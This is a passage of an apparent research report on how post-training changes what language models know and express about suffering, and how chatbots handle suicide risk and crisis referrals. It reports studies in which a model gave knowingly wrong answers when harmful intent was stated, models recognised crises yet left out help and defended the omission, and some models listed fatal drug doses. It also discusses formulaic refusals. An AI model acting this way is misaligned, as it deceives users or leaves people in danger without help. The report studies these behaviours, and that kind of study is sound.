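The team patched activity from one model into the other to test whether the content at these locations had changed, which a map of the locations cannot show. Base-model activity almost always worked in the tuned model, but tuned-model activity often failed in the base model. Post-training seems to have kept the old representations usable and added new ones that do not work in the base model. The finding is strong evidence against removal of these facts, but some alteration remains possible.

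The researchers also compared how the models separate truth from falsehood. For each model, they subtracted the average internal activity on false statements from the average on true ones to get a "truthfulness direction". A classifier using the base model's direction identified whether statements were true or false from the tuned Llama's activity with 81–99% accuracy, always within four percentage points of a classifier using the tuned model's own direction.

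For refusal, by contrast, the direction that separates harmful from harmless requests in the base Llama had little in common with the one in its assistant. When the team added the assistant's own refusal direction to harmless requests, the assistant refused all of them, compared with 8% when they added the base model's direction. So post-training preserved simple facts and the model's representation of truth but largely replaced its mechanism for refusing, as we would expect if the knowledge were only unspoken.

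But the facts in the patching tests were mostly about cities, the sizes of numbers and the meanings of Spanish words, and none were people's accounts of their own experience. Whether a city is in France has a definite answer, and the model had to give it in one word after seeing four worked examples. The question "Does it get better?" has no such answer. A good reply draws on how often other people improved, what they meant by improvement and what they did in the meantime, and this knowledge is presumably spread over far more of the network than the location of Paris. Post-training could leave simple facts like that intact and still change what a model has learned about how long-term pain usually goes.

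### A right answer that the model does not give

A small experiment by Anthropic researchers shows how knowledge can go unspoken. Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, gave Claude 3.5 Haiku 129 questions with two possible answers each, and it answered every one correctly. When they added a statement that the user intended to use the answer to do harm, accuracy fell to 48.1%. Intervening on the model's internal refusal signals raised accuracy to 93%, so the model had not lost access to the facts.

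The researchers present this as an informal, preliminary result. It is still worrying, because the model gave wrong answers when it might have declined to answer, and a user cannot tell such an answer from a correct one or from a mistake made out of ignorance. This report calls it distortion when a model gives a wrong answer but still knows the right one. Goel and colleagues tested stated harmful intent, and a message about despair may or may not have a similar effect.

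### Predicting what people do

Knowledge of people may be preserved less well in post-training than knowledge of cities. Binz and colleagues built Psych-201, a collection of transcripts from psychology experiments with 208,021 participants and almost 26 million responses. Each transcript contains the instructions and everything the participant saw and chose. The researchers gave models the transcript up to each response and measured the probability they assigned to the participant's actual response.

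Base models predicted people better than their tuned versions in almost every comparison. The average gap, measured as Cohen's d (the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread), was 0.11 for instruction-tuned models, 0.14 for models with extra training in reasoning and 0.07 for those trained to process images. These effects are small by the usual conventions, but they appeared in every kind of experiment. The gap has also grown. In Qwen, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba, the gap for instruction-tuned models was 0.02 in Qwen2, 0.04 in Qwen2.5, 0.13 in Qwen3 and 0.16 in Qwen3.5, while the base models kept getting better at predicting people.

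In the experiments with a fixed set of options, the tuned models' top-ranked answers matched people's choices less often than the base models' did. Post-training had therefore changed which answers the models ranked first, so the tuned models' worse predictions can't be explained only by their putting more probability on the same answers. That alone would make predictions worse without changing the top answer. Suppose 60% of people choose option A and 40% choose B. A model that gives A a probability of 60% predicts their choices as well as possible. A model that gives A 95% still ranks A first, but its average penalty, the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual choice, is 1.23 instead of 0.67.

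That looks more like alteration than the results on cities do, but it could still be a change only in what the model expresses. The tuned models predicted people even worse when the researchers formatted the transcripts as a chat, which suggests that some of the loss depends on whether the model is responding as an assistant.

Telling the models about the participant did not improve their predictions. The researchers put an interview before each transcript that gave the person's age, gender, nationality and education and, where available, clinical diagnosis and questionnaire scores. The effect on predictions ranged from −0.02 to 0.02. A user who tells an assistant to answer as a 50-year-old woman with nerve pain may therefore get an answer that sounds right but is no closer to what such a woman would say. Base models gained just as little, so post-training is not the cause.

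Post-training does not have to make models worse at predicting people. After researchers fine-tuned the model Centaur on an earlier, smaller collection of the same kind, it predicted people better on tasks it had not been trained on, with an average effect of 0.28. Most developers train their models to be correct and useful, and that goal may be what makes the models worse at predicting people.

Psych-201 covers suffering only indirectly. Some of its experiments concern depression, anxiety or catastrophising, but they mostly record how people with these traits gamble, explore and learn from rewards. A model could predict those choices badly and still contain knowledge of what people write about their depression, or the reverse.

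### A case where post-training adds distress

Post-training does not make all models calmer and blander. Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders (2026) found in *Gemma Needs Help* that it had the opposite effect on one family of models. They gave models puzzles, many of them impossible, and repeatedly told them that their answers were wrong. After eight rounds, more than 70% of conversations with Google's Gemma 27B contained strongly negative language, such as statements that it was giving up or breaking down. The figure was below 1% for every non-Google model they tested.

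The researchers compared base and tuned versions of Gemma, Qwen and Olmo to find out which stage of training was responsible. To include the base models, they gave all six models the opening of a reply to continue. They took these openings from 20 of Gemma's frustrated replies, cut either shortly after the start or just where the emotional language began, and had another model paraphrase them to hide Gemma's style. Each model wrote 50 continuations for each opening, and an AI judge scored them for frustration from 0 to 10.

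The three base models behaved similarly, and none had an average score above 1.5 on the number puzzles. Post-training lowered the scores of Qwen and Olmo and raised Gemma's. The tuned Gemma expressed high frustration in 6% of its continuations of neutral openings, compared with 2% for its base model and none for the tuned Qwen and Olmo.

So the direction of the change depends on how the developer trains the model, and a finding about one company's assistant may be wrong for another's. Training can also differ in whether it changes only the model's wording or its internal activity too. When Soligo and colleagues gave Gemma further preference training on only 280 pairs of replies, highly frustrated replies fell from 35% to 0.3%, and signs of negative emotion in its internal activity also weakened.

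The study looks at what the model says about its own failures. An assistant that never complains about a puzzle may still be able to describe a patient's despair accurately, and Gemma's outbursts do not show that it understands despair any better.

### How far a trained character reaches

Whether knowledge stays unspoken may also depend on the setting. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Lindsey wrote for the Anthropic team that studies models' internal workings. The team reported that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. An assistant with such training might be guarded when a user writes about their own pain, but frank when asked to summarise a patients' forum or write a short story about the same illness. A researcher who tested only the first setting would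 underestimate what the model knows.

In May 2026, Anthropic reported that training Claude on documents about the principles it should follow, and on stories about AIs behaving admirably, improved its behaviour on tests that looked nothing like that material. Training only on examples of the desired behaviour was often not enough. If that holds elsewhere, an assistant that learned caution from examples of safe replies may be cautious mainly in conversations that resemble them, while one that learned a cautious character may be cautious everywhere.

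Huang, Chen and Dong (2026) found in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* that later training can reverse the effects of post-training.

It is getting harder to judge what a model knows from what it writes. According to Lindsey, Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. This is one reason the team examines internal activity directly.

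### A decisive test on suffering

A decisive test would be to ask a base model and its tuned version the same questions about an illness or loss, and have people who have lived through it score the answers. The best candidate would be a fully open model like Olmo 3, because researchers could check that patients' accounts were in the training data and, if any knowledge went missing, see at which stage.

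The questions should come from people with the condition, and cover what it feels like as well as what to expect. The base model would answer inside a patients' forum thread, where its knowledge of patients' accounts is most likely to appear. The tuned model would answer each question twice, once as written and once with an explicit request for what patients have reported. If only the second answer matched the base model's, the knowledge was unspoken. If both fell short, the researchers would have to examine the model's internals and retrain it briefly before they could suggest that the knowledge had been removed.

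Style could distort the comparison, since base models ramble and assistants are polished. One remedy, suggested by Soligo and colleagues' use of paraphrase, is to rewrite all the answers in the same plain prose before scoring them. Someone would need to check the rewrites against the originals to make sure they keep the odd details that make testimony valuable.

Several people with the same condition should score each answer without knowing which model wrote it, because one person's six years of nerve pain may be quite unlike another's. They could mark which statements match their experience, which are wrong and what they would have wanted to know at the time. Ideally they would score replies to other people's questions, if Shapira and colleagues are right that raters are most biased towards agreement when judging replies to their own. Clinicians should separately check claims with known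 answers, such as survival estimates, and mark any advice that would be dangerous to follow, so that omitting it isn't counted as a loss.

*Aligning with Lived Experience* (2026) is closer to this subject than the work on cities and gambling tasks. It fine-tuned small models to write mental health support and scored their replies on emotional tone and on how well they fitted different ways of coping. Supervised fine-tuning followed by preference training raised the coping-strategy scores of two general-purpose models, Gemma-4-E4B and Qwen 3-4B, by about 60% on average, but raised those of a medical model, MediPhi-Instruct, by only 7%. The general-purpose models improved most on posts about meaning-focused coping, in which people try to make sense of what has happened to them.

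These results show that post-training can improve replies about suffering by at least some measures. But the study compares models before and after extra training for this one purpose, so it cannot show what ordinary post-training did to them earlier. Even a large gain in scores could mean either that the models learned something new or that the training brought out what they had already learned from people's accounts in pretraining.

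## Testimony that should not be passed on as it stands

Some of the accounts a base model learns from could lead to a reader's death. Some people write online to encourage others to starve or hurt themselves. Others credit a diet with curing their cancer, or tell newcomers that nobody with their illness ever gets better. A developer who restored everything an assistant had learned from sufferers would also restore this material.

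### Why a base model's testimony needs a filter

Harmful and helpful writing often appear on the same sites. *Preventing suicide* (2023), the World Health Organization's guidance for journalists, warns of websites that promote suicide and message boards where vulnerable people have learned about methods. It also notes that people at risk often feel less alienated when they use social media, and that some say their online activities have reduced their suicidal thoughts. *Are recovery stories helpful for women with eating disorders?* describes a similar mixture in online communities that promote eating disorders. Members exchange bad health advice, and some visitors want to learn anorexic habits, but a main attraction is support that people can't get face to face. A developer who removed all such sites from the training data would also remove the supportive writing on them.

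A base model produces whichever kind of post best fits the text before it. A hopeless reply fits a hopeless message better than it fits a calm question about the same illness, so the person in most danger could get the bleakest answer. This is an inference from how base models work, and researchers would need to test how large the effect is.

Training data also makes false cures look better than they are, because the people they harm most do not live to write about them. Suppose 1,000 people give up an effective cancer treatment for a diet, and 50 of them do well for some years, perhaps because the earlier treatment had already worked. If most of the 50 post about the diet and few of the other 950 do, a model trained on every post will make the diet look effective, and training it on more testimony of the same kind would not correct the error.

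Despair can mislead in a similar way. "It never gets better" may accurately describe one person's ten years with a condition and still be false for most people who have it. Other members of a forum can object to the claim, but someone who gets only that sentence from an assistant won't see their objections.

### Suicides after news reports

The best evidence that a true story can harm its audience comes from research on news coverage of suicide. Researchers call the rise in suicides that follows some coverage the Werther effect, after the hero of a Goethe novel whose suicide some readers apparently imitated. In 1974 the sociologist David Phillips compared months when American newspapers ran a front-page story about a suicide with months when they did not. Suicides rose in 26 of the 33 months with such a story.

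More than 100 studies have followed. According to WHO, the better ones show that suicides rise by an average of 13% in the one to two months after sensational coverage of a celebrity's suicide, and that suicides by the same method rise by about 30%. The increase usually peaks within three days. *The Werther effect of celebrity suicides* (Ha and Yang, 2021) used daily figures from South Korea for 2005 to 2018 and found 16.4% more suicides within a day of such reports.

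These studies are observational, and Sisask and Värnik, who reviewed 56 articles on the subject in 2012, warned of reporting bias. But several patterns suggest that the coverage causes at least some of the deaths. The rise in suicides is larger where more people see the story and among people who resemble the person who died. If the reports only brought forward suicides that would have happened anyway, we would expect a matching fall afterwards, but there isn't one. And after Viennese newspapers adopted guidelines for reporting one kind of suicide, that kind fell by 75% and the city's overall suicide rate fell by 20%.

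An assistant's reply reaches one person rather than millions, which should limit the harm it can do. But the assistant can choose an account that closely matches the user's age, illness and circumstances. If resemblance makes a story more powerful, a badly chosen match could harm the user more than a newspaper article would.

### Stories of people who got through a crisis

In *Responsible communication on suicide in the media is essential* (The BMJ, 2020), one of the researchers behind a 2020 meta-analysis of the Werther effect, writing as someone whose own life was at stake, asked for studies that would "untangle the helpful and harmful aspects of different stories". Some work of this kind already existed.

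For *Role of media reports in completed and prevented suicide* (2010), Niederkrotenthaler, Voracek and colleagues collected 497 articles about suicide that Austria's 11 largest national newspapers published in the first half of 2005. For each article, they compared the suicide rate in the week from publication with the rate two weeks earlier, counting only the area where more than a tenth of people were exposed to it.

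Suicides tended to fall after articles about people who had considered suicide but not attempted it, with a correlation of −0.15. One of these articles described an entertainer who had lived with severe chronic pain for 37 years. When the researchers grouped articles by overall content, those about people who had found another way through a crisis had a correlation of −0.11. Suicides tended to rise after repeated reports of the same death (0.12) and after articles that repeated myths about suicide (0.13). The researchers named the protective effect after Papageno, a character in Mozart's *The Magic Flute* who plans to kill himself until three boys remind him of other options.

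These correlations are weak. A correlation of −0.11 accounts for about 1% of the variation in the rates, and only 26 articles focused on suicidal thoughts without an attempt. The team also tested more than 40 features of the articles, so a couple would probably look significant by chance. Nobody knows whether the people who stayed alive had read the articles. But the result for suicidal thoughts held up when the researchers accounted for the newspaper, the month and the articles' other features. *Is the narrative the message?* later reported the same contrast, with suicides falling after protective stories, rising after harmful ones and changing little after other stories.

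The Austrian sample contained 234 articles about completed suicides, nine times as many as about people who had suicidal thoughts but did not act on them. If the news in an unfiltered pretraining corpus has similar proportions, a base model that continues a typical article about suicide will usually write about a death.

Randomised trials give firmer evidence of cause. *Effects of media stories of hope and recovery on suicidal ideation* (Niederkrotenthaler, Till and colleagues, 2022) uses individual data from eight trials with 2,350 participants in Austria and Australia. Participants read or watched either a story of hope and recovery or something unrelated, such as an article about flu vaccination. Six of the trials used personal stories of coping with a suicidal crisis. Among the 569 more vulnerable participants in those six, the stories reduced suicidal thinking by 0.22 standard deviations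 (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.39). If scores follow a bell curve, the average participant given a recovery story had less suicidal thinking than about 59% of the control group.

When the analysis included participants with low vulnerability, the reduction was only 0.06 and could easily have been zero. The stories had no clear effect on willingness to seek help. Among vulnerable participants, the reduction was 0.22 when people described their own recovery. It shrank to 0.13 and was no longer statistically significant when the team added material in which professionals or peers spoke instead. This is weak evidence that first-hand testimony has an effect that expert advice does not.

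"Vulnerable" mostly meant scoring above the middle of the sample on a questionnaire, so many of these participants were probably not in serious danger. The trials measured suicidal thoughts rather than attempts, followed people for at most four weeks, and all came from members of the team that pooled them. One trial did recruit 266 adults with recent suicidal thoughts or a recent attempt. *Low-threshold secondary and tertiary suicide prevention measures* reports that an article by someone with personal experience slightly lowered participants' suicide risk for at least a week. The effect was stronger in people with a recent attempt, and there was no sign of added short-term risk.

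Giving people more stories over a longer period does not necessarily help them more. Slade, Rennick-Egglestone and colleagues (2024), in *Effectiveness and cost-effectiveness of online recorded recovery narratives*, gave people with experience of psychosis a website that eventually held 659 accounts of recovery from mental health problems. After a year, their quality of life was not clearly better than a control group's. A related trial of 1,023 people without recent psychosis found a gain of 0.13 points, about half of the 0.25 the team considered clinically important.

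Even a hopeful story about recovery can make someone feel worse. *The impact of mental health recovery narratives on recipients* draws on interviews with 77 people who had recovered or were recovering from mental health problems. Other people's stories gave some of them hope and a sense of connection, but could also leave a person feeling inadequate, pessimistic or burdened. Stories helped more when they seemed authentic, and could have less effect on someone in a crisis.

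Some evidence also supports withholding all testimony. *The Werther Effect, the Papageno Effect or No Effect?* describes an early study in which suicides among young women in Detroit fell while the city had no newspapers. But if Detroit's papers resembled Austria's, their absence mainly removed reports of deaths. The same review reports that suicide attempts did not rise after an 11-part series in Edinburgh about a suicidal person who got help from the Samaritans, a suicide prevention charity. The evidence as a whole favours selecting among testimonies over withholding all of them, which would also remove the stories that help.

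### What WHO asks of journalists

WHO asks journalists who report on suicide to make this kind of selection. Much of its guidance would also suit an assistant that draws on testimony. The right-hand column below adapts the guidance for that use, but the adaptation has not been tested in trials.

| WHO's advice | A version for an assistant using testimony |
|---|---|
| Leave out the method, the place and the contents of any suicide note | Cut these details and keep the rest of the account |
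| Do not present suicide as a solution or blame it on a single cause | Do not repeat a claim that pain alone drove someone to suicide |
| Tell stories of people who coped and found help | Prefer accounts that explain what the person did |
| Avoid making the person seem heroic or miraculous | Include slow and partial recoveries |
| Use the stories of several people | Draw on more than one account |
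| Lead with facts and avoid repeating myths | State what is true without quoting the false claim first |
| Do not repeat stories of suicide unduly | Do not keep supplying them to a user who asks for more |

WHO bases its advice about myths on studies in which readers of "myths versus facts" articles tended to remember the myths. An assistant that quotes a false cure to debunk it could likewise leave users remembering the cure.

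WHO also asks journalists to tell readers where to find help, which resembles a crisis referral. In the 2010 Austrian study, articles that gave contact details for a support service preceded slightly higher suicide rates (a correlation of 0.10), but the link was no longer statistically significant after the researchers accounted for other features. They suspected newspapers tended to put useful information in otherwise sensational articles.

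The guidelines are better supported as a whole than individually. *Systematic comparison of recommendations for safe messaging about suicide in public communications* looked for research on similar advice for public campaigns and found no data that could support or refute any particular recommendation. A developer who turned each line of such guidance into a fixed rule would be more confident than the evidence justifies.

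### Three harder cases

The meaning of a forum post that says "I stopped fighting it and that helped" depends on the thread, though a crude filter might treat it as encouragement to give up. In a thread about nerve pain, the writer may mean that they stopped waiting for the pain to end before making plans, which could be useful to a newcomer. In a thread about anorexia, it could mean that the writer gave in to the urge not to eat. In a thread about suicidal thoughts, it could mean that the writer let the thoughts pass without arguing with them, or that they felt relief at having decided to die.

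A filter has to evaluate the post together with its thread. An assistant can pass on the advice and add the missing detail, for example that this person stopped planning around a cure but carried on with treatment. If the thread doesn't make the meaning clear, the assistant should leave the post out. Research on suicide stories is little help with the nerve-pain version, which describes neither a suicidal crisis nor a recovery.

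A survivor's account that includes the attempt is closer to what researchers have studied, but the trials that Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues pooled in 2022 deliberately excluded stories with near-fatal acts. In the 2010 study, the 44 articles that focused on an attempt had no detectable link with suicide rates. *Social Media Influencers and the Papageno Effect* (2025) describes an experiment with posts by a fictional influencer, modelled on the account of Kevin Hines, who survived a suicide attempt and now speaks about recovery. Those posts dealt with hope and healing, so the experiment does not show what effect a description of the attempt itself would have.

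WHO encourages stories about finding a fulfilling life after a suicide attempt. An assistant following that advice would say the attempt happened, leave out how and where, and give most of the space to the years since. It would need particular care if the survivor says the attempt finally made people listen. That may well be true, and someone who feels ignored could take it as a reason to attempt suicide too. The assistant might instead describe the help that worked without presenting the attempt as the way to get it.

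Suppose a woman with advanced cancer writes that she ended chemotherapy because it was using up the time she had left, and that she is glad she did. Someone facing the same decision could learn things from her that a survival estimate leaves out. Her post is honest, but it could also persuade someone in a different situation, whose cancer is curable, to refuse treatment that would save them. The assistant can report her reasons, state that her cancer was advanced, and use clinical evidence about the user's own disease to describe the likely results of treatment.

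If she had written that stopping chemotherapy cured her, the assistant should not pass that on as a reason to stop. But her actual post should be handled differently from a post about suicide, because patients are entitled to decline treatment. An assistant that hid every account of doing so would be suppressing testimony, even if its developer meant it to be cautious.

### When the assistant cannot tell who is at risk

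All of this assumes the assistant knows something about the person asking. Critics can fairly object that a general assistant often doesn't, and that a story which helps most users might contribute to another user's death.

Suppose 10,000 people ask an assistant whether their pain gets better, and 100 of them are at serious risk of suicide. A classifier correctly flags 90 of the 100 and wrongly flags 5% of everyone else, which is 495 people. About 85% of the 585 people flagged are flagged in error, and the classifier misses ten people who are at risk. If the assistant withholds testimony from everyone flagged, most of the people it refuses could safely have had it. If it shares testimony without restriction with everyone else, the ten people missed also get the dangerous material.

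Newspaper editors also cannot know who will read an article, so media guidance restricts content for every reader. An assistant could likewise leave out methods, encouragement of self-harm and false cures by default, whatever it believes about the user, and judge risk only for the accounts that remain.

If the assistant withholds those remaining accounts from anyone who might be vulnerable, it may deprive the people who would benefit most. Vulnerable people seem to be the most susceptible to harmful stories about suicide, but in the trials they were also the ones whom stories of recovery helped.

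Context can make a user's question clearer. A user who has spent several messages comparing treatments is probably asking about treatment, but one who has mentioned giving away their belongings may be asking something else. The assistant can check by asking, "Are you wondering what else to try, or whether you can keep going?" It can also let users rule out subjects in advance. Slade and colleagues' website hid stories about topics a user had asked to avoid, such as self-harm, and opened with a story that had made earlier readers hopeful.

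None of this is reliable. People conceal suicidal thoughts, particularly if they expect an honest answer to end the conversation, and a person who is safe today may reread the same reply when they feel much worse. Slade and colleagues also asked users after each story how hopeful it made them feel. An assistant could ask the same question and use the answer to choose the next account, but it would get no answer from users who had already left.

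## Crisis referrals and when models give them

A crisis referral is a reply, often scripted, that directs a person to a hotline, an emergency service or a professional. An assistant often gives one when it cannot tell whether a user is in danger but someone else might be able to. In the United States, the referral usually names 988, the national Suicide and Crisis Lifeline, which people can call or text.

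A referral can accompany an answer or replace it. If someone asks whether nerve pain ever gets better after six years, an assistant could describe what usually happens, ask whether they are thinking about suicide, and give a crisis line number in case they are. Giving only the number leaves the question unanswered, which may protect some people but deprive others of an answer they needed.

### Where referrals come from

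Some referrals come from post-training. OpenAI wrote in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) that it trains its models to direct people to professional resources such as crisis helplines. The company compiled detailed guides to good and bad replies in sensitive conversations and used them to teach the model and to score it. This training changes the model's weights, so the model may also give referrals in products other than ChatGPT.

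A referral can also come from a different model than the one the user chose. In September 2025, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said that the system may switch models partway through a conversation on an emotional subject, deciding message by message (quoted in Willison, 2025). ChatGPT tells users which model is active if they ask, but those who don't ask may notice only a change in tone.

Some referrals appear in a banner that a classifier triggers, as with Claude. The banner can fail to appear even when the model replies well. Moen (2026), in *what ai chatbots get wrong in a crisis*, cites a test in which a consumer health chatbot showed its crisis banner in only 4 of 14 cases involving suicidal thoughts.

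### Why companies want them

When a user is in immediate danger, an assistant can do little to help. Someone who has taken an overdose needs an ambulance, and a chatbot cannot sit with them until it arrives. In NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026), Holly Wilcox, who directs a suicide prevention centre at Johns Hopkins, said that a person who intends to die needs a human who is trained to assess suicide risk and can get them into care.

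Companies also face lawsuits. By December 2025, eight families had sued OpenAI over a relative's suicide or mental health crisis, according to Speaking of Suicide's *Chatbots and Suicide* (2025), an article by the suicide specialist Stacey Freedenthal. A hotline number is easy to add and to point to afterwards, which probably makes referrals attractive to a company's lawyers, but this doesn't show that fear of lawsuits determined any particular wording.

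None of these reasons requires the assistant to stop talking. In *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk*, Judd, Vaz and colleagues cite research in which asking patients about suicide did not cause suicidal thoughts and may have reduced them. They also cite a review of nearly 50 years of trials, in which treatments that addressed suicide directly worked better than those that avoided it.

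But that research is about clinicians, who can follow up. Sentio's *Original Research* (2025), from a Californian training programme for therapists, calls it an open question whether an AI system should continue such a conversation. Continuing might help the user feel supported until they reach a person, but since the system can do so little to keep them safe, it might be more responsible to stop and insist that they contact someone.

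### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model on 3 October 2025, according to its *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025). More than 170 clinicians had contributed by writing ideal replies, rating the model's replies or advising the company. OpenAI also expanded access to hotlines, redirected sensitive conversations to safer models and added reminders to take breaks.

OpenAI estimated that replies about suicide and self-harm that fell short of its guidelines became 65% less common. On more than 1,000 deliberately difficult test conversations, the new model followed the guidelines 91% of the time, compared with 77% for the previous version. Clinicians who reviewed replies to difficult conversations found 52% fewer undesirable replies from the new model than from GPT-4o, an older model.

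Most of these figures measure agreement with OpenAI's guidelines, which favour referral, so they can't show whether referrals helped people. The clinicians also agreed with one another only 71–77% of the time about whether a reply was desirable.

OpenAI's published examples suggest that it does not want a referral to end the conversation. In one, a user believes that aircraft are stealing their thoughts. The model's reply disagrees, suggests ways to calm down, lists people the user could talk to and mentions 988. It then asks which part feels most frightening.

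A person may also reveal a plan gradually, or mention despair in one conversation and ask about medication in another. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) described "safety summaries", short notes that a separate model writes about earlier signs of serious risk. ChatGPT keeps them for a limited time and uses them only when relevant to a serious safety concern.

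OpenAI reported that safe replies about suicide and self-harm improved by 50% in long conversations, and by 39% in tests that spanned several conversations. It gave no starting rates, so a 50% improvement could mean a rise from 20% to 30% or from 60% to 90%. Graders gave the summaries 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy. Some summaries presumably contained errors, which could make ChatGPT unduly cautious with a user in later conversations.

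That month OpenAI also announced an optional feature that lets adults name a friend, relative or caregiver as a contact (*Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT*, 2026). According to Digital Watch's *OpenAI introduces a trusted contact safety feature in ChatGPT*, that person may receive a notification if automated systems and trained reviewers conclude that the user may have discussed self-harm in a way that suggests a serious safety concern. The feature partly answers the objection that a chatbot can only suggest help.

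The feature works only for people who set it up beforehand, and many may not know it exists. When NPR tested it for *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026), ChatGPT did not mention it to a new user. When she asked about it directly, the voice version at first suggested she was thinking of another app. OpenAI told NPR that adoption was good but gave no numbers.

In focus groups run by the psychologist Ursula Whiteside, people who had survived suicide attempts or were living with suicidal thoughts said they wanted to choose a contact while they were thinking clearly. Jennifer Lockman, also a psychologist, pointed out that people seriously considering suicide often believe they are a burden, so those who have never told anyone about their suicidal thoughts may be reluctant to name a contact.

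OpenAI announced parental controls for teenagers in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025). In *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents*, Chakarian (2026) covered a report that found the alerts had not worked as intended.

Anthropic's combination of training, system prompt and banner has the advantage that the model can keep talking while the interface supplies the phone number.

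### What the laws require

At least two American states now require some chatbots to have a crisis protocol, as Moen notes. New York's law on AI companions, in force since November 2025, requires operators to make reasonable efforts to detect suicidal thoughts and self-harm, and to refer the user to a crisis service. California's Senate Bill 243, in force since January 2026, requires operators of companion chatbots to maintain and publish a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm. The protocol must include referring users who express thoughts of suicide or self-harm to a hotline or text line. People harmed by a violation of the California law can sue.

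Both laws target chatbots that can sustain something like a human relationship, and how far they cover general assistants is less clear. A banner would probably satisfy the duty to refer, so neither law seems to require a model to end a conversation. But California's wording about content is broad, and a cautious company might apply it to a person's account of getting through a suicidal crisis, even though such stories reduced suicidal thinking among vulnerable people in trials.

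From July 2027, California will also require operators to report each year how many referrals they issued, but not whether anyone called.

Judd and colleagues note that Illinois prohibited language models from providing mental health services in August 2025. They argue that lawmakers should also consider the harm a chatbot may do by withdrawing when a user mentions suicide.

### Recognising a crisis without acting on it

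In *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis* (TIME, October 2026), Nix reported that chatbots are good at spotting distress but frequently fail to refer users to resources. A benchmark Scale AI published that month supports this, though the failures are mostly less stark than the headline suggests.

*DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 models on 718 invented conversations about suicide and self-harm. Clinicians and crisis counsellors wrote the users' messages. For each conversation, they listed what a good reply should do and weighted each item by importance. They usually made these lists by heavily revising a model's draft. Three AI judges checked the models' final replies against the lists. On a sample of 75 conversations, the judges agreed with clinicians at least as well as the clinicians agreed with one another.

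The table shows the weighted share of items that models satisfied for six of the seven kinds of behaviour in the test. One model scored highest on five of the seven.

| Behaviour | Median model | Best model |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding moralising | 98.2% | 99.2% |
| Avoiding harmful content | 94.5% | 97.0% |
| Showing compassion | 85.2% | 96.9% |
| Recognising the crisis | 82.5% | 93.3% |
| Giving resources the person can act on | 70.3% | 86.6% |
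| De-escalating | 46.0% | 74.6% |

Models did best at avoiding what they shouldn't do and worst at helping the person through the crisis. In 35.3% of the conversations where a model fully recognised the crisis, its final reply left out at least one step towards help that the clinicians wanted, such as a referral to a particular crisis service.

Some coverage, including *35% of AI Chatbots Fail Mental Crisis Interventions* (Voss, 2026), misread that figure to mean that the models had not directed users to a hotline. But when Rein and colleagues examined 200 of these conversations, they found that the models named a crisis line or emergency service in 77% of them and offered no route to human help at any point in only 5.5%. By that estimate, models left people with no route to help in about 2% of the crises they recognised. More often, their guidance was generic or incomplete.

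The scoring also favours longer replies, which satisfied more items. The top-ranked model's typical reply was 747 words long, compared with 320 across all the models. Adjusting statistically for length moved that model from first place to seventh. Someone in acute distress may not read 747 words, so extra length could raise a reply's score while making it less useful.

The researchers then tested whether models could recognise what they had left out. They showed 22 of the models one of their own failed replies next to one that did what the clinicians wanted, and asked which was the better message to send. They also told the models what the clinicians wanted and asked which reply met that requirement. For 85% of the lost points, weighted by importance, the model could identify the reply that met the requirement but did not choose it as the better message. It failed to tell the two replies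 apart for only 4%.

Most of these failures do not come from missing knowledge. When models left out resources, they explicitly defended the omission in 39% of cases. The clinicians' writing style may be part of the reason models preferred their own replies. Only 10% preferred the clinicians' reply to their own, but 34% preferred a suitable reply by another model when Rein and colleagues substituted one.

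Preference training is meant to make models favour some replies over others, so it could have caused this preference. However, the study included no base models for comparison, and the reply a model chooses from a set may differ from the one it would write.

### Questions that do not sound like a crisis

Models have more trouble when the person doesn't say they are in danger. *Between Help and Harm* (Arnaiz-Rodriguez, 2026) sampled 2,046 test messages from about 239,000 in 12 public mental health datasets. GPT-4o mini sorted them into six kinds of crisis, such as suicidal thoughts, self-harm and violent thoughts, and a "no crisis" group that contained 60% of them.

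Five models answered each message three times, with no system prompt and no earlier conversation. GPT-4o mini then scored the replies from 1 (harmful) to 5 (fully appropriate), using criteria from psychologists, practitioners and people with lived experience. Its scores were within one point of human experts' scores 84% of the time, while two experts were that close to each other 95% of the time. GPT-4o mini was also one of the five models tested, but its replies received the lowest average score, so the scoring showed no obvious bias in their favour.

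Across all messages, between 0.3% and 2.8% of each model's replies got the lowest score. The rates were higher for messages about self-harm, at 17.5% for Grok-4-fast, 4.8% for Llama 4 Scout, 2.9% for GPT-4o mini, 1.9% for DeepSeek V3.2 and at most 1.2% for GPT-5 nano. All five models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

Many of the worst replies answered questions that looked like requests for information. When asked what dose of an ordinary medicine would be fatal, Llama 4 Scout listed doses for several drugs and gave emergency numbers only at the end. The study found that models gave such answers even to messages they could label as signs of a crisis when asked to classify them. The models in DistressBench likewise did not always act on a crisis that they could recognise in another task.

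Other tests had similar results. The company Mpathic tested models with 300 role plays of 10–15 turns, designed by 50 clinicians, Axios reported in *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026). The models handled explicit suicide risk better than less clear cases. In a separate set of conversations, they often missed signs of eating disorders, which can look like ordinary talk about dieting or fitness.

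### Referrals that do not help

A reply can include a referral and still be inadequate. In Arnaiz-Rodriguez's study, GPT-4o mini often responded to people who disclosed a crisis by apologizing, saying it could not provide the help they needed, and recommending a professional. Formulaic answers like these typically scored 3 out of 5, and 27% of the model's replies about suicidal thoughts scored in the middle range. GPT-5 nano gave more detailed replies, often with regional helplines and simple ways to calm down. This suggests that OpenAI's later training reduced the problem, though the two models may also differ in their pretraining.

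Grok-4-fast and Llama 4 Scout sometimes opened with a warning, such as a suggestion to contact a professional, and then explained how to do the dangerous thing. These replies would pass a test that only checked for a referral.

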